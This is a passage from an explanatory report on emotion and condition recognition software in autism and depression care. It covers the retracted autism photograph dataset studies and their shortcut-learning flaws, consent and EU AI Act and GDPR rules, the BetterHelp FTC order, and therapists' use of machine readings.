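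Developers could also retrain their models on autistic people. *Computer vision in autism spectrum disorder research*, a review of work from 2009 to 2019, describes a method that adapted existing models to autistic children and recognised their expressions more accurately. The combined system that Kiejdo and colleagues trained on autistic children did much better than FaceReader, though it also used body signals.

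Retraining a model can correct for an average difference, such as less use of the eyebrows in anger, but it can do little about differences between autistic people. Keating and colleagues found that autistic participants' expressions were more idiosyncratic than other participants', and Rum and colleagues' storytellers ranged from very easy to read to misleading. A model fitted to the average autistic face would still misread many autistic people. It also would not help adults who do not know they are autistic, because the clinic would have no reason to use it for them.

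Adapting software to each person is more promising. Ellenberg and Krug, who work on virtual reality, suggest letting users see and correct how the software interprets their expression, and turn it off. They also insist that it should adapt to people without pressing them to change how they express themselves. In a clinic, this would work best with patients who can recognise their own feelings and have several appointments, which leaves out many people with alexithymia and anyone on a first visit.

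A personal baseline would also have to allow for the setting. Miller, Conner and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Mixed-Neurotype Dialogue*, surveyed 154 autistic adults aged 18 to 35 about what helps or hinders them in conversation. Most said the place affected how they communicated. In loud or unpredictable surroundings, some lost words, repeated scripted phrases or withdrew from the conversation. Software that learned someone's usual manner from recordings made at home could mistake the effects of a noisy waiting room for a change in mood.

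## The autism photograph dataset and the retracted papers

The software in this case classifies faces, not emotions. Researchers trained neural networks to judge from one photograph whether a child was autistic, and several reported accuracies above 90%. Nobody had established that the children's diagnoses were real, or that their parents had agreed to this use of the pictures. The case matters here because developers train and test emotion recognition software in much the same way, so the same mistakes can produce an equally impressive score. (One of the retracted papers did set out to detect emotions in autistic children.)

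### Where the photographs came from

Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, created the dataset in 2019. He downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and posted them on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing machine-learning data, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. The set contained more than 2,900 photographs, half labelled autistic and half labelled not autistic. Lu and Perkowski (2021) report in *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children* that he could not get pictures of autistic children from institutions or other verifiable sources, so he searched the internet, including Facebook groups on autism.

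Kaggle removed the dataset for violating its terms of service, according to a comment Piosenka posted in May 2022. He then put the files on Google Drive, and other people uploaded copies to Kaggle. One copy grew to 3,374 images, according to *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a scathing blog post about medical papers built on dubious data. Two copies disappeared from Kaggle after The Transmitter asked Google and Piosenka for comment.

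### The retractions

Springer Nature noticed the dataset in autumn 2025, when it investigated two suspicious papers and found that both had used it. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, had reported one of them for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. The publisher searched its catalogue and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, beginning in November. It also decided to remove the text of all but one, leaving only the title and retraction note.

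The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). By March 2026, IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). An expression of concern warns readers but leaves the article in place. Dozens of papers from other publishers still had no notice.

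PLOS One retracted and removed two papers in December 2025. Two Frontiers journals retracted one each in May 2026, and Wiley and the Institution of Engineering and Technology retracted another in August. Elsevier retracted some articles but issued only an expression of concern for a 2023 paper in its journal Heliyon.

Researchers often disagreed with these decisions. According to PLOS One's retraction notice (2025), the emotion paper's researchers said they had used the Kaggle data in good faith and followed what they considered standard practice in computer science. That is probably true, but it means the standard practice is itself at fault. Tim Kersjes, who handles research integrity at Springer Nature, told MedPage Today that computer science venues may be less alert to privacy than journals of psychiatry or paediatrics. A spokesperson for the publisher said its quality filters check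 for problems such as plagiarism and cannot catch a dataset like this one. Kersjes said editors and peer reviewers are responsible for spotting it. Lu and Perkowski had given them some warning four years earlier by questioning the quality of the photographs in print.

Researchers have continued to use the data since the retractions. In *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health* (June 2026), Kaur, Singh and colleagues reported 96.2% accuracy on 200 test images from a 2,936-image version of the set. They may have averaged several runs, because a single test on 200 images could give 96.0% (192 correct) or 96.5% (193 correct) but not 96.2%. They acknowledge that the dataset lacks information on age, sex, ethnicity and cameras, but their description of it does not discuss consent or how the diagnoses were established. Their paper appeared in Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience, which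 in 2023 had retracted another paper based on the same photographs.

### How a network can reach 95% without detecting autism

An early version of that retracted paper, *Diagnosis of Autism in Children using Facial Analysis and Deep Learning* (2020), is still available as a preprint. In it, Beary, Hadsell and colleagues propose that "the diagnosis of autism can be done effectively using only a picture". They added two layers to MobileNet, a small image recognition network, and trained it on 2,654 of the photographs. It then classified 265 of 280 test photographs correctly (94.64%).

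If the labels had been random, the network would have scored about 50% on photographs it had not seen. The high score is therefore evidence that the two halves of the dataset differ, but it can't show that autism is the difference.

Beary and colleagues report that some photographs appear in both the training and the test data, and that this probably raised the accuracy. This is the leakage described earlier for voice recordings, but it is unlikely to explain all of the accuracy. If a fifth of the test photographs were duplicates and the network got all of those right, it would still have classified 93% of the others correctly. Removing exact duplicates would not solve the problem, because the dataset doesn't identify the children, so researchers can't make sure that different pictures of the same child are all in the training data or all in the test data.

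A program could classify the photographs better than chance using only the child's sex. *Towards Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children With Autism*, one of the papers that Frontiers retracted in 2026, reports about three boys for every girl in the autistic half of the dataset and roughly equal numbers in the other half. A program that labelled every boy autistic and every girl not autistic would be right for 75% of the first half and 50% of the second, or about 62% overall. Age could also help a program tell the groups apart. Beary and colleagues mention unsuitable age ranges in the data and say they would like the two groups to have similar ages.

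The source of the pictures may matter most. The half showing autistic children came from websites about autism, and the other half came from elsewhere on the internet. If the first half contains more family snapshots and the second more professional portraits, the network can tell them apart by lighting, sharpness, pose or how broadly the children smile. Cropping the pictures to the face, as Beary and colleagues did, would leave most of these clues in place. The interviewer's questions in DAIC-WOZ gave depression models a similar shortcut.

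Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, told The Transmitter that the varied angles, lighting and expressions would make any real facial differences much harder to detect. Variation has this effect when it is the same in both halves of the dataset, but when it is more common in one half, it creates false differences, which is the shortcut problem. Nobody appears to have measured how much of each kind of variation the dataset contains.

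The labels may also be wrong. Bishop points out that nobody can confirm whether any of the children is autistic without knowing who they are. A parent in an autism group may post a picture of a sibling, and some children labelled non-autistic may be autistic. The test labels are as unverified as the training labels, so a network that reproduced every mistake would score 100%.

Beary and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses, but they expected an improved dataset to bring accuracy to "about 95%". Removing duplicates and matching ages could well lower it. Hosseini, Beary and colleagues published a journal version in Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience in 2022. The journal retracted it 16 months later because the study design did not justify the conclusions (Frontiers Editorial Office, 2023). The retraction notice does not mention consent. The article's page now shows about 110,500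 views and 59 citations.

### The same photographs, different children

Two teams have taken networks trained on the Kaggle photographs and tested them on images of children from elsewhere. Lu and Perkowski used pictures of children in China. Mohammadi, Rezaei‐Hachesu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, used stills from videos of children in Tabriz, Iran. Mohammadi's team took its training photographs from a collection uploaded to Kaggle in 2023, which has the same number of training images as the version Kaur and colleagues used.

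| Network trained on Kaggle photographs | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Beary and colleagues | 280 photographs from the same dataset | 95% |
| Lu and Perkowski | 294 photographs from the same dataset | 82% |
| Lu and Perkowski, same network | 226 photographs of children in China | 51% or 54% |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, EfficientNet-B2 | 19 children in Iran | 42% |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, ResNet50 | The same 19 children | 68% |

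(Lu and Perkowski's published figures for the Chinese photographs contradict each other, hence the two percentages.)

Always giving the same answer would be right for 50% of the Chinese photographs and 53% of the Iranian children. Lu and Perkowski's network nearly did this with the Chinese photographs. By their count, it labelled 204 of the 226 autistic, including 98 of the 113 that showed non-autistic children. The Iranian results are too imprecise to show much about either network, since the 95% interval for the better one runs from 43% to 87%.

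Lu and Perkowski attribute the failure to ethnicity. About 89% of the children in the Kaggle set were white, and facial proportions that are ordinary in one population can be unusual in another. In the Kaggle test photographs, the network also wrongly flagged six of the eight non-autistic Black children as autistic, compared with 20 of the 133 other non-autistic children. Eight children is a small sample, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously. However, the Chinese photographs also came from different places and probably different cameras, so ethnicity may be only part of the explanation.

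As a remedy, the researchers trained a new network on the Chinese photographs, and it reached 95% accuracy on others from the same collection. These diagnoses were much more reliable, because the autistic children attended a rehabilitation centre for autism in Shandong. But the other children's photographs came from kindergartens and schools, so the network could again have learned to recognise where each picture was taken. When the researchers trained another network on both collections, it assigned 95% of the test photographs to the correct one. The ethnic difference between the two groups of children would have made that easier, but the result still shows how readily a network can learn where a picture comes from.

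Mohammadi and colleagues' study has a similar weakness. After further training on 55 local children, their better network classified 17 of the 19 test children correctly. They had kept each child's pictures together when dividing the data, and had standardised the camera, its distance and its height. But they filmed the autistic children in a clinic and the others in a kindergarten, and 81% of the autistic children were boys, compared with 55% of the others. The network could have improved by learning to recognise signs of autism, differences between the rooms or the children's sex. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that networks can learn patterns specific to a dataset, and say their results don't establish diagnostic accuracy.

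### Public photographs and consent

When a Kaggle user raised these concerns, Piosenka replied that he had not violated anyone's privacy because all the pictures were public, and asked "how can one be more ethical than to try to foster early detection".

Gail Alvares, an autism researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, rejects the first part. People who put a picture on the internet do not necessarily consent to its use in research, she told The Transmitter, and she doubts that these families did. A mother who posts her son's photograph in a support group expects other parents to see it. Piosenka's dataset put such pictures in a folder labelled "autistic" that strangers could download, which amounts to a claim about the health of a recognisable child, and perhaps a false one. (The next section covers the legal rules on health data.)

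Bishop called the way he had assembled the dataset "absolute bonkers", and her criticism undermines the second part of his defence. Early detection is a good aim, but it could justify using the photographs only if they could help achieve it, and a dataset without confirmed diagnoses can't show whether a detection method works.

Removing names does not solve the privacy problem, because anyone who knows a child can recognise the child's face. *ASD2-TL∗ GTO* (Almars, Badawy and Elhosseini, 2023), the Heliyon paper under an expression of concern, describes its data as publicly accessible and anonymised. Mohammadi and colleagues treated their own local pictures as identifying data. They obtained written consent from parents and did not release the images, but they still trained their networks on the scraped ones.

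Some papers printed the children's faces, which spread the pictures further. PLOS One removed the faces from one article a week before it removed the whole text (second retraction notice, 2025), and Wiley redacted the pictures from the article it retracted in August 2026 (journal's retraction notice, 2026). New readers can no longer see the faces in these articles, but publishers cannot recall copies already downloaded.

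### Facial structure as a research question

Bishop and Alvares both say that clinicians cannot diagnose autism from facial features. Alvares points out that it is still legitimate to ask whether autistic and non-autistic people differ in facial structure on average. The face and brain of a fetus develop at around the same time, so whatever alters one might also alter the other. Lu and Perkowski cite studies in which boys with autism differed from other boys in the distances between points on the face, and another in which autistic children's faces were less symmetrical.

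Such differences between groups can be real but useless for diagnosing one child, because the groups may overlap almost completely. They are also hard to measure in ordinary snapshots, because a slight turn of the head changes the apparent distance between the eyes, and a smile changes the shape of the cheeks and mouth.

Alvares says that a sound study would need a large, tightly controlled set of images, obtained with consent, of children whom clinicians have confirmed to be autistic or not autistic. Mohammadi and colleagues also call for data from several centres, records of age, sex and recording conditions, and independent experts to settle the diagnoses. Researchers would also have to photograph both groups in the same rooms with the same equipment and match them for age, sex and ethnicity. To develop a diagnostic aid, they would need to include children referred for assessment who turn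 out not to be autistic, and then validate the aid at another clinic.

Before any of this, researchers could run a much easier check by blanking out the faces and training the same network on what remains of each picture. If the network can still tell the two groups apart, their pictures differ in something other than the children's faces.

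## Consent and data protection: the medical exception in European law

As far as anyone knows, nobody asked the parents of the children in the autism photographs whether researchers could use the pictures. A clinic can easily ask its patients, and in the European Union (EU) the AI Act requires it to at least tell them when it uses software to recognize their emotions. The Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical reasons, and treats most other emotion recognition as high-risk. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers in any country, so American companies must comply if they sell in the EU.

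### Is depression an emotion?

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning measurements of their body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, gait, heartbeat or eye movements. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban covers software that infers emotions from how somebody types, but not software that infers them from written text.

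A language model that looks for depression in a patient's written messages would therefore fall outside the emotion rules. A model that reads a transcript of speech probably would too, though the Commission's examples concern typed text. In the interview corpora, words were much more useful for detecting depression than the sound of the voice, so the law regulates the less useful signal more strictly. An employer that scanned staff emails for signs of low mood would not break this ban, but it would very likely break data protection law.

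How the definition applies to condition-only tools, which classify people as depressed without naming an emotion, is less clear. The European Commission writes that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. But it also lists detecting depression and autism among the medical uses of emotion recognition, and says "emotions" should be understood broadly. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the line between mood and emotion is also unclear. Low mood is a main symptom of depression, so a court could decide either way.

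The answer makes little difference to whether a tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also classifies software as high-risk if it infers people's health from biometric data and sorts them into categories. Its example is a system that analyses patients' gait for early signs of disease. A system that analyses their voices for signs of depression works in much the same way.

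If a court decided that tools that detect only a medical condition do not recognise emotions, an employer could test its staff's voices for depression without breaking the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The Act separately bans software that uses biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, but health is not on that list, so this ban would not apply either.

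### A clinic, an employer and a school

A clinic that uses a voice test on its patients does not need the medical exception, because the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. The clinic is a workplace for the doctor, but the European Commission places practitioners who use it during an examination outside the ban. Software that listens to a consultation may also analyse the doctor's voice. The Commission accepts this where it cannot be avoided, provided that clinics take precautions against screening staff and make sure the results do not harm staff. A manager who used the recordings to find out which doctors sounded unhappy would probably be breaking the law.

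Suppose an employer offers the same voice test to its staff as a health benefit. If the test counts as emotion recognition, the employer needs the medical exception, which the European Commission interprets narrowly:

- Therapeutic use means use of a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements.
- The employer must have an explicit need, and must consider whether something less intrusive would work.
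- General monitoring of stress or wellbeing does not qualify.

The Commission writes that a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work "would not be covered by the exception and would remain prohibited".

Making the test voluntary would not clearly make it lawful. The Commission lets call centres use emotion recognition to train staff if the results never reach the human resources department and cannot affect anyone's job, but it makes no such exception for detecting depression. An employee could still take the test with her own doctor. If a company doctor used it in a private examination, the case would be borderline, because the Commission permits emotion recognition in medical examinations but not depression detection at work.

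The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions. Few employers will want to be the test case, because fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The rules for a school that wants to screen pupils for autism depend on whether the software infers emotions. SenseToKnow measures gaze, head movement and facial movement without labelling emotions, so it may fall outside the ban on emotion recognition in schools. The European Commission lets schools track pupils' eyes during online exams if the software does not infer emotions. Rasool's home-video system assigned an emotion to every frame, so a school using something similar would need the medical exception. It would have to use a CE-marked device and show an explicit need, which would be difficult if it tested every pupil, whether or not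 anyone had concerns about them.

Even an app outside the ban would probably be high-risk, because it would infer a child's health from biometric data. If the school used the result to decide what level of education suited the child, the app could also fall into a separate high-risk category.

The Commission treats assisting autistic people differently from detecting autism. Under the medical exception, employers and schools may use emotion recognition to assist autistic employees or students, for example by helping them understand the emotions of colleagues. Such software would read the faces of people who are not receiving treatment, and those people would have to be told about it. It could also mislead the people it is meant to help, for example by leading an autistic student to conclude that a friend was angry when the friend was only concentrating.

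### High-risk duties and when they begin

A depression or autism tool can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. One is to fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emotion recognition and sorting people by health. Providers can normally exempt a tool on this list if it does only a minor task, but not if it profiles people. A depression score almost certainly counts as profiling, because it uses personal data to evaluate someone's health. According to the European Commission's draft, having a clinician make the final decision does not change the classification.

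According to the MDCG (2025), a group of national device regulators, an AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs such an assessment. A text-only depression tool can therefore fall outside the emotion rules and still be high-risk if the company sells it for diagnosis.

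For AI built into another product, the European Commission counts false positives and false negatives as possible failures, and it counts damage to mental health as harm. A missed case of depression can therefore be relevant to safety even if nobody was physically injured.

The makers of high-risk tools must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical records and state the tool's accuracy in its instructions. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no minimum. Clinics must assign trained staff to oversee the tool, and makers must design it to help those staff stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence.

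None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
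| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A voice test sold as a medical device may be high-risk in both ways. Its maker would follow the assessment procedure in device law. The European Parliament and Council did not state a separate starting date for tools that fall into both groups, so the safest reading is that the duties begin on the earlier date.

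A tool already on sale when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore launch a voice test in autumn 2027, leave its design unchanged and avoid these duties for years. It would still have to comply with medical device law.

The draft guidelines could also change. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and companies could comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the target for a final version was the end of 2026.

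### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and is unaffected by the postponement. It defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act, covering only data that can identify a particular person. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which this may have mattered. Budapest Bank had used AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings of customers and employees. Hungary's data protection authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, but treated the information as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify it as biometric.

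Diagnostic tools raise this problem less often, because their results concern health. The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, including data about mental health. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that information gets the same protection even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies even if the information is incorrect. A depression flag is therefore health data even when it is wrong, as most flags from Kintsugi's test would be at ordinary rates of depression.

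By the same reasoning, a recognisable photograph in a folder labelled "autistic" would be health data. The AI Act's ban on scraping faces would probably not apply to the scraped autism photographs, because the European Commission excludes from the ban collections used to train AI without identifying anybody.

The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception allows processing that is necessary for diagnosis or treatment, under the responsibility of a professional bound to secrecy. Data protection law may therefore allow a clinic to run a voice test without the patient's consent, just as it allows the clinic to write medical notes without it. The clinic must still inform the patient, and national medical law may separately require consent to an examination.

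Because the exception covers only "necessary" processing, a test's accuracy affects whether a clinic can rely on it. Giving everyone the PHQ-9 would find more depressed patients than Kintsugi's test and requires no recording, so a clinic that relied on this exception would need a good reason to record people. It might have one for patients who cannot read the form or tend to leave it blank, but it would need evidence that the software works for those patients.

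If a clinic collected recordings to assess patients, the GDPR requires a separate justification for giving those recordings to the software company to train a new model, because that is a different purpose. For employers and schools that use the medical exception, the European Commission goes further and writes that they may not use the data for any other purpose.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that computers make alone and that seriously affect people. When health data is involved, such decisions require explicit consent or a specific law that serves a substantial public interest. A clinic that automatically moved patients with low scores to the bottom of a waiting list could break this rule. The rule can apply even when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated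 decision if the person who receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a system's flags could count as automated decisions if a clinician accepted nearly all of them without further questions.

Data protection can also hinder fairness testing. To test whether a depression tool gives wrong results for autistic people, researchers have to know which patients are autistic, which is health data. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias when strictly necessary. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI. A clinic could now check its own tool for such errors, under strict safeguards.

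### Listening in the background

In its slides for the US advisory committee, Kintsugi described a patient speaking normally during a video appointment while its software ran "quietly in the background" and sent the clinician a signal. It called the process "invisible to the patient". The slides do not mention telling patients about the software or asking for their agreement, though "invisible" might only mean that patients had nothing extra to do, and a clinic could tell them about the software when they registered. The slides also include a testimonial from Dreavita, a mental health platform whose clinicians called the software a "sixth sense" for when patients were starting to struggle. Patients might reasonably want to know that their clinician is using such software.

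Organisations in the EU, including clinics, must now inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, whether the software works live or on a recording (McCann FitzGerald, *AI Transparency*, 2026). Since the duty covers both types of system, a company can't avoid it by arguing that depression is not an emotion. A clinic can inform people in writing, aloud or with an icon, as long as they notice and understand the message, and must do so no later than their first exposure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

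The notice does not have to be long, and a clinic can often combine it with its privacy notice, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The same law firm warns that giving notice does not make an unlawful use lawful. A poster in the waiting room that mentions "AI-supported care" would tell patients almost nothing. To make a real choice, they would need to hear something like this:

> While we talk, a program will analyse your voice for signs of depression. About four in five of the people it flags are not depressed, and it misses more than a quarter of people who are depressed. If you are autistic or have a speech difficulty, we don't know how well it works for you. I will see the result, and it will go into your record. The company will not keep the recording. You can say no, and I will ask you some questions instead.

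The error rates in this example are approximate and come from applying the published results for version 1 of Kintsugi's test to the general population. A clinic would have to use figures for its own tool and patients. It would also have to check that its contract with the company matches what it tells patients about the recording.

Developers can't justify secrecy by arguing that people may speak less naturally when they know software is listening. The participants in Kintsugi's study knew they were making recordings, so the published accuracy figures already apply to people who know they are being recorded. A company that wants to claim better results for unprompted conversation would have to test it on people who had agreed to take part.

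### Who can refuse?

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and an organisation should not rely on it where a clear imbalance of power makes free choice unlikely. A patient who has waited months for an appointment may worry that refusing will annoy the doctor or be taken for a symptom. A severely depressed patient may agree because arguing takes too much effort. Employees have even more reason to worry, since their employer decides whether they keep their job.

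A clinic can make it easier for patients to refuse emotion recognition by asking before the appointment, so that they do not have to refuse the doctor face to face, and by leaving the software off unless they agree. It can offer the PHQ-9 questionnaire or a conversation instead. It can also keep refusals out of the medical notes, where another doctor might see them as a lack of cooperation. If nobody ever refuses, the clinic should suspect that patients do not feel free to.

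A clinic that relies on the exception for medical care should not ask for consent under data protection law and then go ahead whatever the answer. It can still give patients a choice, and for a test with this many errors it should. A patient who refuses a blood test may leave the doctor without information that is otherwise unavailable, but the doctor loses very little when a patient refuses a voice test.

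Parents normally decide whether a young child takes a medical test. The GDPR's age limits, which range from 13 to 16 by country, concern children's consent to online services and do not determine who can consent to a medical test. A toddler cannot understand an autism screen, but staff can still stop if the child turns away or cries. Older children can understand a simple explanation and should have a say. Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* reports that, under the draft transparency guidelines, notices should be particularly evident where children are involved.

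Parents' decisions about testing can also affect their child in adulthood. A flag for autism could stay on a school or medical record for years, even if a specialist later rules autism out. A teenager who hides autistic traits from classmates may not want a school's software to reveal them to teachers. Refusing is also harder when a school runs the test, because parents may fear that their child will lose extra support. It would be safer for a health service to run the test, keep the recording and share only what the family agrees to share.

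Some autistic people need more time to answer, prefer writing to speech or find unexpected questions stressful. A clinic could send them the explanation beforehand, with a concrete description of what will happen, and let them answer in writing or with a symbol. According to McCann FitzGerald, the AI Act's transparency article does not create new accessibility duties, so clinics have to look for such duties in other laws.

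Staff should also avoid guessing consent from a patient's manner. A patient who masks may smile and nod while wanting to refuse, and another may agree without looking up or changing expression. The clinic should not run the voice test on patients who do not speak, or who use a device with an artificial voice, because it is useless for them.

### The scores Kintsugi released

After Kintsugi closed, its developers published *dam-dataset* on Hugging Face for anyone to download. It covers 15,147 recordings from the sets used to validate and test the company's last model, and contains the model's depression and anxiety scores but not the recordings. It also has fields for each participant's answers to every question on the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire, and for their age, gender, ethnicity, US state, income and preferred language.

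The release is useful because outsiders can calculate the model's accuracy, including for men, older people and different ethnic groups, and try different thresholds. But they have to trust that the scores are genuine because, as the developers acknowledge, nobody can rerun the model without the audio. Keeping the audio private was still right, since friends or colleagues could recognise a voice, and people may have mentioned private details while talking about their hobbies.

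The developers write that they removed all personally identifiable information, but removing names and voices may not make people anonymous. The validation and test sets came from 11,400 people. If they were spread evenly across 60 ages and 50 states, fewer than four people would share each combination of age and state. Gender, ethnicity and income would then single out many of them.

A person can be unique in the data without being identified. A stranger would not know which 43-year-old woman in Ohio a row describes, or whether a particular woman took part. But a relative who knew she had taken part might find her row and read her answer to the PHQ-9's ninth question, about thoughts of suicide or self-harm. This risk is probably small for most participants, but it is avoidable. Age bands and regions would serve most research almost as well, and the developers could have given the detailed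 version only to researchers who agreed not to identify anyone.

The documentation does not describe what participants agreed to. If they consented only to the development of a voice test, publishing their answers for any use had a new purpose, which the company would have had to justify separately under the GDPR. However, the GDPR probably does not apply to most of these recordings, which appear to come mainly from Americans.

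### American protection and the BetterHelp order

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most companies that offer health apps directly to the public. HIPAA would normally protect the results of a voice test that a clinic used on its patients, but often not the results of the same test downloaded as a wellness app. HIPAA also has a standard method for removing identifying details that allows data to include state, gender, ethnicity and ages up to 89, so a release like Kintsugi's might well satisfy it. Some states have stricter rules, such as Washington's law on consumer health data and the Illinois law on AI in therapy.

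Where HIPAA does not apply, people depend largely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling company. People who signed up had to answer questions about their mental health, and BetterHelp promised to keep this information private. According to the FTC, BetterHelp then gave users' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. For example, it used the fact that people had been in therapy before to help Facebook find similar people to advertise to.

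BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's final order, in July 2023, required it to pay $7.8 million and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The company must also get people's express consent before sharing such data with certain outside companies for other purposes, and must ask companies that already received the data to delete it. About 800,000 customers were eligible for refunds, an average of less than $10 each.

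The BetterHelp case shows that American regulators can treat signing up for therapy as sensitive health information even where HIPAA does not apply. A company that secretly sold depression scores from a voice app could face a similar case. But the FTC acted years after the sharing began, and its case rested partly on the claim that BetterHelp had broken its promises. A patient in the EU has a right to be told before software analyzes their voice, whether or not the company has misled anyone.

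### Is the medical exception too wide?

Critics can fairly ask why the AI Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it in hospitals. The Act's preamble raises doubts about the science in general, including limited reliability and large differences in expression between cultures and individuals. These problems also apply to patients, and a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a bad performance review. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended a general ban with exceptions for "certain well-specified use-cases", such as health. The Act instead leaves clinics outside the ban without specifying which medical uses are acceptable.

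There is good reason, though, to treat doctors and employers differently. Doctors have a duty to act in the patient's interest and keep the results confidential, while an employer may benefit from avoiding people who are likely to take sick leave. This difference is a better response to the concern about power than to the concern about reliability, which lawmakers have mostly left to medical device law and to duties for high-risk systems, which have not yet taken effect.

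Device makers complain of too much regulation. Their industry association, MedTech Europe, says it wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The Commission had proposed something similar in December 2025, moving medical devices to the part of the Act with lighter direct obligations (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The 2026 amendments moved machinery there but not medical devices. Companies will therefore have to meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those in device law (Eglovitch, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, 2026).

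MedTech Europe (2026) argues that a single set of rules would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping standards high. Duplicated paperwork burdens companies, especially startups, without benefiting patients. The amendments partly address this by letting the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where other product law gives equal protection. Companies can also add the AI checks to the quality systems they already have for medical device law. A tool like Kintsugi's lacks published results against a clinical diagnosis, which is a bigger obstacle than either law.

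The workplace ban is the rule most likely to block something useful, because a man who never sees a doctor might speak to an app for half a minute at work, particularly if his employer could not see the result. Employees lose little from the ban at present, however, since Kintsugi's test was worse at finding depression in men than in women, and an employer can already give staff a link to an anonymous questionnaire. If a voice test were shown to find depressed people whom questionnaires miss, it would be reasonable to let an independent health service offer it at work and keep the results from the employer.

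Requiring clinics to give patients accuracy figures would probably help more than narrowing the medical exception. Under the AI Act, a company will have to state its tool's accuracy in the instructions for the clinic. The patient has a right to know that the software is being used, but the duty to inform them does not cover how often it is wrong.

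## Therapists relying on machine readings of emotion, and the Illinois ban

A patient can refuse a voice test or ask how often it is wrong, but the therapist who receives the result has to decide how much to believe it. Psychotherapists would face that decision more often than most clinicians, because they see the same person for months and could get a new result every week.

Some software works during the session. Kintsugi, for example, intended its voice test to give "a gentle cue for the clinician to explore further". Note-taking programs turn a transcript into a draft of the record afterwards, which may include a line about the patient's mood. Other products collect data between sessions from a phone, watch or journal app, and give the therapist a severity score before the next appointment.

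The effect of a machine reading on a therapist depends on when it arrives. A live cue appears while the patient is still talking, so the therapist cannot check it. A summary after the session affects what the therapist remembers and what a colleague who takes over the case will believe. A score delivered before the session can settle the therapist's view of the patient's week before the patient has described it.

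### What therapists miss

The best argument for giving therapists machine readings of emotion is that therapists are bad at noticing when treatment is failing. In 2005, Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict which of 550 patients would end therapy worse off than they began. The therapists named three patients, only one of whom was among the 40 who got worse.

Regular questionnaires reduce this problem somewhat. The patient fills in a short form before each session, and a program compares the score with the usual course for people who started at a similar level. The program warns the therapist if the patient is off track. The 2021 paper *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration, and deterioration*, by de Jong and colleagues, pooled 58 studies of such feedback, with 21,699 patients. Feedback improved symptoms by an average of 0.15 standard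 deviations, or 0.17 among patients who were off track, and fewer patients dropped out.

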